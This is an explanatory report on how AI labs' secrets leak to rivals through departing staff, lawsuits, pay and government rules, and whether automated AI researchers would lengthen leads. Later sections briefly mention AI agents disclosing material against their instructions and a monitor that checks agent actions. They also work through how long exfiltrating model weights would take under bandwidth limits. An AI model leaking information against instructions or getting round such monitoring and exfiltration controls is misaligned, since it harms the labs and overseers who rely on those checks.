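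A lab can't easily stop a departing researcher from taking a new job as a precaution. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. Courts in some states have blocked moves they thought would inevitably lead to disclosure, but California's courts have rejected that approach. Trade-secret law therefore protects files much better than tacit knowledge.

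### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause is easier to enforce, because the employer only has to show where the person now works. But in California these clauses are nearly always void. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, invalidates contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for owners who sell or leave a business.

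Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. Others had credited California's more open business culture, which Gilson thought came partly from the law. Trade-secret law was similar in both states, and too slow and expensive to stop most departing employees. But Massachusetts also enforced non-competes, while engineers in California could take what they knew to a nearby firm.

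Gilson's argument also explains why companies wouldn't have chosen California's ban on noncompete agreements themselves. Each company would like to bind its own staff while hiring everyone else's. If they all bind their staff, knowledge stops spreading and they may all end up worse off. The ban prevents this, although the lawmakers who passed it in 1872 didn't have the chip industry in mind. Gilson warned that other regions shouldn't automatically copy California, because companies may spend less on research if departing employees can take discoveries with them too easily.

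The Michigan study supports the claim that non-competes reduce job changes, but it doesn't show that California's ban on them made Silicon Valley rich. Californian employers have also tried to limit competition for engineers. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and others of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

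Google DeepMind can use non-competes for its staff in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some staff had clauses lasting six months or a year, during which Google kept paying them. Google said it used the clauses selectively.

The earlier model of the leak gives a rough idea of what such a wait achieves. If a secret takes an average of six months to reach rivals by routes other than people, the share of a leaver's secrets that are still secret after t months is

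e^(−t/6)

This is 37% after six months and 14% after a year, so most of the specific methods she knew would be common knowledge by the time she started, but her judgment would still be useful. Google would have paid her for a year in which she did no research. If she had known about the clause when she was first hired, she might have asked for more money or chosen California.

The US has no general federal ban on noncompete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission issued one in April 2024, but a Texas judge struck it down that August before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. Regulation of noncompetes is therefore left mostly to the states, though the commission can still challenge individual employers.

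British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than reasonably necessary. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed a three-month limit but never passed it. The Labour government published new options in November 2025, including a time limit, a complete ban and a ban for people below a certain salary, and took comments until February 2026. A three-month limit would make DeepMind's reported clauses much less useful, since by the same formula 61% of a leaver's secrets would still be secret when she started her new job.

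### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

California's labs can't use non-competes, so they sue over trade secrets instead. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* also cite the lack of other legal protection for AI technology as a reason for these suits.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. It accused him of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also let xAI start gathering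 evidence early.

Such an order is meant to prevent harm while a case continues, so it isn't a finding that Li stole anything. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports that Li denies wrongdoing.

xAI sued OpenAI separately that September. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) describes the complaint, xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get confidential information. OpenAI had supposedly targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, and offered them a lot of money to steal code on their way out.

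Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight people who had left for OpenAI around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI then asked for six months to look for evidence. The judge refused, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

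By June, xAI's case rested on one event. Li had allegedly revealed how xAI trained Grok 4, including its reinforcement learning methods, in a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains why this wasn't enough. xAI needed to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. It asked the judge to infer three things:

- Li showed or read out a slide marked "confidential".
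- OpenAI's engineers took the word to mean that the contents belonged to xAI, rather than that Li had promised OpenAI to keep his recruitment quiet.
- They realised that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive.

Each step had an innocent explanation that xAI hadn't ruled out. Lin also held that a company doesn't legally "acquire" a secret just by listening to someone who volunteers it. OpenAI would have needed to take active steps to get the information. She dismissed the case for good on June 15.

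Job interviews are a fairly safe way for a lab to hear about a rival's work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the court's view that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. A candidate who answers too fully still takes a legal risk, as does a lab that knowingly uses a secret it has heard.

Lin ruled only on what xAI had alleged, so she didn't decide whether any of its secrets had helped OpenAI. Mondaq notes that xAI had asked the court to infer this from the fact that people who allegedly took confidential material went on to do similar jobs at a competitor. This would have been hard to prove even at trial. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proof of use one of the thorniest questions in such cases. The accused lab can say that it developed the method independently.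 The best evidence against this would be in the lab's code and internal messages, which the accuser normally can't demand until a judge has found its allegations sufficient for the case to proceed.

xAI gave notice of an appeal on July 13, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records. OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs the same day, saying the suit "should never have been filed" (Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). It lost that argument on September 30. According to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, the judge found that xAI's allegations had fallen short but weren't objectively specious. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

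### Apple against OpenAI

Apple's suit, filed on July 10, 2026, has gone better so far. It concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, so it reveals little about frontier AI, but it shows what kind of evidence works. The defendants are OpenAI, io Products (a device company OpenAI bought in 2025), and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Liu allegedly kept an Apple laptop, used a bug to get into shared folders after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. As Mondaq points out, this would be active acquisition, which xAI failed to allege against OpenAI.

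OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations. OpenAI also says Apple's case depends on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

On October 14 Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed material during the case and to copy 14 employees' devices for examination. Apple had first asked for a much wider search, which Davila called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer told the court that only "a few bad apples" among the roughly 400 people who had left for OpenAI were a problem (The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*).

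Hours before the October 14 hearing, OpenAI made its own accusations in a court filing, and on November 27 it countersued. It alleges that a man who spent six months at OpenAI sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, returned to Apple and presented OpenAI's plans to senior executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets this way. OpenAI is also challenging contracts that stop former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. Neither company has proved its claims of theft, and *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) gives the trial date as July 19, 2027.

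Apple got OpenAI's promise 96 days after it sued. A hardware company can wait that long because a device may take years to design. But at the AI frontier, Anthropic matched GPT-5.5 Pro in 47 days, so a secret may no longer matter by the time a court order arrives three months later.

The law has been more effective against individuals who take files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. A researcher who sees that case, or the one against Li, has good reason not to take files but much less reason to worry about what she says in conversation.

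### Telling people less

Labs can also limit the knowledge that leaves by publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training compute and data, citing competition as one reason. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back important papers on generative AI for six months.

Withholding a paper keeps rivals from learning the method by reading it, but it also means that no outsider will find a mistake in the method or improve on it. Many researchers want to publish because their reputations depend on it, so a lab that forbids this has to pay them more or risk losing them. The ban could therefore keep secrets out of papers but lead more researchers to leave and take those secrets with them.

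Some labs share each secret with only part of their staff, as Amodei says Anthropic does. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1 could discuss it in shared offices only with others on the project. Such limits can greatly reduce what a departing employee knows, but they also stop colleagues from helping each other.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who all talk freely. There are 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950, pairs who could have a useful conversation. If the lab splits them into five closed groups of 20, each group has 190 pairs, or 950 in total. A researcher who leaves would then know roughly a fifth of the secrets, but the lab would lose about four-fifths of the possible conversations. In practice the loss would be smaller, because people mostly need to talk to their own team. But in a conversation between teams, someone may recognise a bug from an earlier project,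 as happened at Hugging Face, or warn another group that an idea has already failed.

A good compromise is to restrict short, valuable secrets, such as the exact mix of training text, and let people talk about everything else. But it is hard to know in advance which discoveries are worth hiding, and if a lab hides its methods from its own safety researchers, they can't point out the risks.

### Paying people to stay

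Most AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the researcher comes to own them gradually, usually over four years. Suppose a researcher receives $8 million of shares on joining. After two years she owns half of them. If the share price has tripled by then, the other half is worth $12 million. She would lose that by leaving, and a rival may have to match it to hire her. The higher share price gives her a much stronger reason to stay without the lab spending any more.

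If the price has instead fallen by three-quarters, she'd give up only $1 million. Vesting therefore works better for labs that are doing well than for those that are falling behind, which may be part of why so many researchers move to the leading labs. It also can't hold someone who already owns most of her shares, or who thinks the lab is dangerous.

Competition for staff weakens these arrangements too. OpenAI used to require new employees to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped this rule, so a new hire could leave sooner and still keep some shares. A rich enough rival can also pay researchers for what they give up by leaving, as Meta's enormous offers show.

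Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs sometimes arrange for investors to buy them from staff. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Sales like this make it easier for staff to stay, because they can buy a house without joining a listed company such as Google. The sales also give people enough money to leave and start a lab, or at least to live without a salary while they look for investors.

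A stock-market listing would make it even easier for staff to leave. About six months after a listing, staff can usually sell their vested shares whenever they like. This would free early employees the most, since they own the most vested shares, and they may also know the most. Shares that haven't vested would still give newer staff a reason to stay.

Some evidence on this comes from other industries. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that went public with companies that planned to but withdrew. Skilled inventors left the companies that went public, and those who stayed became less productive, but the companies also attracted new inventors. *Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) found that going public led more employees to leave for start-ups, with no similar rise in moves to established companies.

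If OpenAI's planned listing has the same effect, we should expect more neolabs about six months afterwards, rather than many more people moving to Anthropic or Google. The effect may be smaller than in those studies because many OpenAI staff have already been able to sell shares.

### Restrictions by governments

Governments can restrict researchers' travel abroad even where companies can't restrict their moves to other employers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the US, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country during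 a review of the deal. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many researchers such restrictions affect.

The limits probably make it harder for American labs to hire Chinese researchers and for staff to talk at foreign conferences. But they also stop those researchers from hearing what Americans are doing, and that loss outweighs the benefit for a country whose labs are behind. Ambitious people may also move abroad early in their careers, before anyone thinks they are important enough to keep.

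The US also has restrictions. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence for many kinds of work that support advanced chip production in China. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the US. Immigration rules also tie some researchers to their employers. An engineer on an H-1B visa can move to another lab if that lab files the paperwork, but starting a company is harder. If she loses her job, she usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor.

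None of these rules stops an American citizen from leaving OpenAI on Friday and starting at Anthropic on Monday. They may help keep knowledge from passing between Chinese and American labs, but the closest race in late 2026 was between companies in the same city.

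## Whether automated research staff would end the leak

An AI agent can't quit and join a rival lab. If AI systems did most of a lab's research, fewer people could take its secrets elsewhere, and the lab might keep its lead for longer. By late 2026, AI was already doing much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but people still made most of the decisions that a rival would want to know about.

### How much of the research AI does

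In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

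Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work is rough. The company based it on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A lab's secrets also aren't spread evenly across its work. Even if Claude led 90% of the tasks, the few people doing the rest could still know nearly everything a rival would pay for.

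OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

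The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. This implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models roughly 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks the total speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

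Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. On November 9, the company said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold on its own. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it was judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

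*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do without a researcher to guide them. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

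The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. In a second test on one of the papers, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes.

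Two papers are a tiny sample, the authors may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents were worst at the skills that rivals hire experienced people for, such as judging which experiment is worth running and when to start again. If this is typical, AI has so far taken over the parts of research that are easiest to copy and left people the parts that depend on tacit knowledge.

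Labs therefore still offer a few researchers enormous sums, more than $300 million in some cases reported by Low. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion in December 2026 comes to about $28 million for each of its 43 team members, although much of it will presumably go on computing. Automation may even raise what labs pay for good judgment, because a researcher who stops a thousand agents from wasting a week saves about nineteen years of work, compared with five weeks for a researcher with five assistants.

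### The argument for longer leads

The argument that automation would lengthen leads has four premises:

1. Much of a lab's valuable know-how leaves in people's heads.
2. Automated research staff don't resign or found rival companies.
3. Once they do most of the research, far fewer people will know the lab's methods.
4. The other ways for knowledge to get out won't make up the difference.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that large organisations find it hard to keep trade secrets, partly because employees have interests of their own. He thought an AI system's parts need not have separate interests, so competitors would find no unhappy staff to hire or bribe. But he was imagining a single system with one set of goals, whereas Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. AI agents have already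 disclosed material against their instructions, so a lab can't assume that they will keep its secrets just because they never resign.

Bostrom also explained why secrecy might matter more if progress became very fast. In past technology races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If an AI system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a follower a few months behind would have no time to copy anything.

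The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how easily AI projects could copy each other's advances in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, partly because knowledge would be hard to transfer between AI systems with different designs. Hanson replied that a new technology usually begins with many competing designs and then settles on a few standard ones, which makes improvements easier to share. He expected progress to come from many developers learning from each other.

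Hanson has been right about the designs so far, because almost every frontier lab uses some version of the transformer. Yudkowsky has a point about transfer, since an engineer can't simply copy a skill from Claude's parameters into GPT-6 Astra. But distillation works even if the two models are very different inside.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought, says that if AI systems inside a lab come to do most of its research, keeping the best models private might become normal. This would slow leaks through distillation as well as through departures. He also guesses that the top human researchers behind the biggest advances may number only in the "double digits", so a lab might not need to replace many people before nearly all its discoveries came from AI.

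Dario Amodei made a related argument about countries in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. This argument depends on China having too few chips, so it could be correct even if every secret leaked. It gives less reason to expect one American lab to keep a lead over another, since both can buy chips.

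### What the remaining people would know

Having fewer researchers doesn't necessarily slow the leak. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 30 of them know any given method, and 1% of the staff leave for a rival each month. On average, it will take a little over three months for someone who knows the method to leave. The lab then automates most of its work and keeps only 50 researchers. If ten of them know each method, the average wait rises to ten months. But if all 50 need to know it to direct the agents, the average wait is two months, which is shorter than it was with 1,000 researchers.

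With the same total budget for keeping people, the lab could spend twenty times as much on each of the 50. It could also divide the secrets among them, but it is hard to keep a lab's research secret from the people who direct it. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people keep control of direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anyone who hired one of those 100 would get someone who had helped direct an enormous amount of research.

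Agents may leave some researchers knowing less about how their own lab works. OpenAI reports that agents are very good at fixing problems with its internal research software. Attendance has fallen at the sessions where its teams help researchers with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. A researcher who never has to fix this software herself learns less about it, so she takes less experience to her next job.

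But a researcher can still question the agents before she leaves. In the earlier example of a lab split into five closed groups, a departing researcher knew about a fifth of its secrets. If her assistant can read every group's documents, she could ask it to summarize the rest. The lab can prevent this by limiting what each person's agents can open, but that makes the agents less useful, just as closing off the groups prevented useful conversations between them.

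Labs can at least keep better records of agents than of people. Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action by its research and engineering agents before they carry it out, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A similar system could flag a researcher who suddenly asked about projects she didn't work on, but it couldn't detect what she later told a friend outside work.

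Automation may also bring new people into the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside with much the same access as employees, because the public otherwise has little way of knowing how fast the technology is moving. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have held back some of this access, partly to protect intellectual property.

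METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It could stop them from publishing that evidence, but a few people outside the company still know what it was.

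### Stealing a whole research staff

A departing researcher takes only what she knows. A stolen model that can do research would have the skills of many specialists, and the thief could run as many copies as he has chips for. The evidence that theft has helped rivals so far is weak, but automation would make theft much more valuable.

Even a very large model can fit on a portable drive. Two trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up two terabytes. A thief could send that much data over a gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the lab limited all data leaving its secure computers to 10 megabits a second, the theft would take over 18 days, and someone should notice. The limit would also make it harder for the lab to send its own model to the data centres that serve customers.

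The parameters contain only part of what the lab has found out. A model picks up general skills in training, but the results of last week's experiments are in documents that the agents look up while they work. A thief who took only the parameters would have very capable researchers who had never seen the lab's latest results. Taking the documents as well would give the thief most of what the lab knew.

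Someone who stole the model that Anthropic uses for its 30,000 agents would still need computing power. With a hundredth of the chips that Anthropic uses to run those agents, he could run about 300 copies, and he would need more chips for the copies' experiments. A foreign government or a large company could do much more with a stolen model than a start-up. But even a few hundred copies could go on making discoveries after the theft, whereas a stolen training recipe is soon out of date.

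Anthropic seems to think preventing theft is worth a significant sacrifice. It had planned to have specific measures against theft in place by the time AI doubled the company's pace of research. It then delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its parameters and the quality of its safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog points out that nobody outside the company can check either date. But Anthropic also told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and it could face legal trouble if that was false.

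If departing staff leaked fewer secrets, theft would do more damage because the lab would have more secrets to steal. A lab whose methods leak gradually may have only a few that its rivals don't already know, while an automated lab could build up a large stock of secrets and lose them all at once.

### Renting the same researchers

A rival may not need to steal the leader's automated staff, because the leader usually sells access to them. Engineers at any company can use Claude or OpenAI's models to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using the models to develop competing ones, but the two companies can't easily tell whether ordinary code will end up in a rival's training software. The rival could also distil the model and run the result itself.

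Customers may only be able to rent automated researchers that are older than the ones a lab uses itself. When METR published its report in early November, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any model the public had seen. It had finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable one said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

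If those estimates are right, Anthropic's own researchers get about twice as much help as a rival could get by using Mythos 5. The estimates are probably too high, because they come partly from informal polls on Slack, and progress at Anthropic has only doubled. People may write code many times faster but still wait as long as before for a training run to finish. But even if the estimates are too high, having the best model a few months early could give a lab an advantage that departing researchers can't take to a rival.

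A lab that keeps a model private earns nothing from customers for it, and a rival may release one just as good in the meantime. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought that labs' best internal models were at most one release ahead of the public ones. They argued that companies couldn't hide their best work when their valuations depended on investors believing in it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. He was defending his company's record on safety, but his account suggests that a model may not be worth more inside the lab than on the market.

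Labs could have more reason to keep their models private as AI does more of the research. Suppose that releasing a model brings in $3 billion over four months, while keeping it private makes the lab's research worth an extra $1 billion because rivals can't rent or distil the model. The lab should release it. If the model becomes such a good researcher that keeping it private is worth $5 billion, the lab should do so, as long as it can still pay its bills.

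Rules could reduce this advantage. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. During that time a lab would have to do this kind of research with older models, some of which its rivals could rent. But outsiders would find the rule hard to check, and a lab that secretly ignored it would gain two or three months on the others.

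### Leaving without the agents

Researchers who leave an automated lab may be able to do much less with what they know, because they leave behind the agents that did most of their work and the chips that ran them. Someone who has spent two years choosing between ideas that agents proposed and tested might also find it hard to work without those agents.

A founder can rent agents, and this may be the cheaper part of the problem. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each use more than $7,000 of AI work a day at public prices, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. A company with 43 people could give all of them the same amount for about $75 million a year, which Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would easily cover.

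But the agents would soon run out of chips for experiments. If they had ten times as many good ideas as people do, the company would need either ten times as much computing power or a very good way of choosing which ones to test. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research wouldn't produce enormous progress by itself, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. METR, however, did not find convincing evidence that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the following year. Anthropic can afford far more chips than a new company can.

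*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the share of AI research spending that goes on capital, such as computing equipment, instead of people. If that share rises sharply, knowledge alone will be worth less to a founder. A departing team can take much of what a lab paid for when salaries make up half the research budget, but very little when they make up only 2%.

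This affects people who start companies more than people who join existing ones. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to Google has plenty of chips and a large automated staff available to her. If she knows which of Anthropic's projects worked, she can have agents test the same ideas on her first day, so her knowledge may become useful to Google much sooner than it would with only human colleagues. Automation could therefore make it more tempting to hire from a rival, even as it makes it harder to leave and start a new lab as Anthropic's founders did.

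### Research at five times the pace

In the original example of the simple leak model, a lab that made one discovery a month had four unshared discoveries at any time, because each took four months to leak. Stopping all leaks through people lengthened the delay to six months, so the lab had six unshared discoveries.

Now suppose that automated staff make discoveries five times as fast, while secrets take as long to get out as before. With people still leaving and talking, the lab has

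5 discoveries a month × 4 months = 20 unshared discoveries

and if nothing leaks through people, it has 5 × 6, or 30. Most of the increase from 4 to 30 comes from speed. Faster research alone would bring the number to 20, while ending leaks through people at the old pace would bring it only to six.

But the other routes may speed up too. Rivals with automated staff of their own could rediscover methods, distil models and study papers faster. If each of these routes also becomes five times as fast, they pass on a secret at a rate of 5/6 a month instead of 1/6. People still pass on secrets at 1/12 a month, so

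1/W = 1/12 + 5/6 = 11/12

and the delay W is about 1.1 months. The lab makes five discoveries a month, so it has about 5.5 secrets. If it stops the leaks through people, the delay rises to 1.2 months and it has six.

| Pace of research | Speed of the other routes | Secrets while people leave and talk | Secrets if nothing leaks through people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 4 | 6 |
| Twice as fast | Normal | 8 | 12 |
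| Five times as fast | Normal | 20 | 30 |
| Five times as fast | Five times as fast | 5.5 | 6 |

People change jobs and gossip at the same pace as before. When everything else moves five times faster, most secrets get out in some other way before anyone has had time to resign, so ending departures adds only about half a discovery to the lab's stock.

A middle case is probably more realistic. Automated staff should be good at rediscovering methods, but they can't distil a model before its owner releases it or read a paper that a lab hasn't published. Suppose rediscovery accounts for half of the leaks through the other routes, and only rediscovery speeds up fivefold. The lab would then have about 8.6 secrets if people still left and talked, and ten if they didn't. If labs also responded to automation by publishing less and keeping their models private, both numbers would be higher.

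A leader with more secrets isn't necessarily more months ahead. If it has 20 secrets and each takes four months to leak, a rival is still four months behind on each one, but has far more to catch up on. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a leader gains nearly five points in four months. At five times that pace, it would gain about 23, almost as much as the difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2.

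The comparison also depends on how many secrets the rival has. If it still makes one discovery a month and these also leak after four months, it has four secrets and the leader has 20. The leader would need about three months to produce the 16 extra secrets, but the rival would need 16 months to produce as many on its own. If the rival also becomes five times as fast, each lab has 20 secrets and the difference disappears.

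### Whether rivals speed up too

The evidence is mixed on whether rivals are speeding up as much as Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index to estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

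Google's and Meta's released models also came much closer to the leaders in the second half of 2026, which doesn't fit well with the idea that automation had already given Anthropic a lead that rivals couldn't close. But those comparisons didn't include Anthropic's three internal models, and its rivals may have had unreleased models too.

OpenAI is also trying to automate its research, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured how many hours its agents worked and how often they succeeded at tasks, while Anthropic estimated the share of its work that Claude leads. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A lab far ahead of its rivals in automating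 research may not want them to find out.

Anthropic regards the causes of its speed-up as a secret worth protecting. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that publishing them risked giving other developers a road map. But the people who know those causes can still resign. For now, each lab relies on human researchers to work out how to automate research, and a rival that hired a few of them could learn to speed up its own research. This might matter more than any single training method they brought with them.

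Small differences in timing could also become more important if AI keeps accelerating its own development. If a leader's pace of research doubles every year and a follower goes through the same stages four months later, the follower always works at about 79% of the leader's speed. It stays four months behind, but the number of discoveries it lacks doubles every year. To increase its lead in months as well, the leader would need another advantage, such as more chips or a method the follower never learns.

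Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could become much faster than that. In its model, better AI can do more research, but new improvements also become harder to find. The paper concludes that the first effect is probably larger, so AI systems that could do all the research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. A four-month lead at the start could then give one lab far better models than anyone else.

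Labs can run only a limited number of experiments at once and need months to train each new model, which would slow automated research. Forethought thinks labs could find ways around both limits. If it is wrong, rivals would have more time to catch up, either by rediscovering the leader's methods or by hiring someone who knows them.
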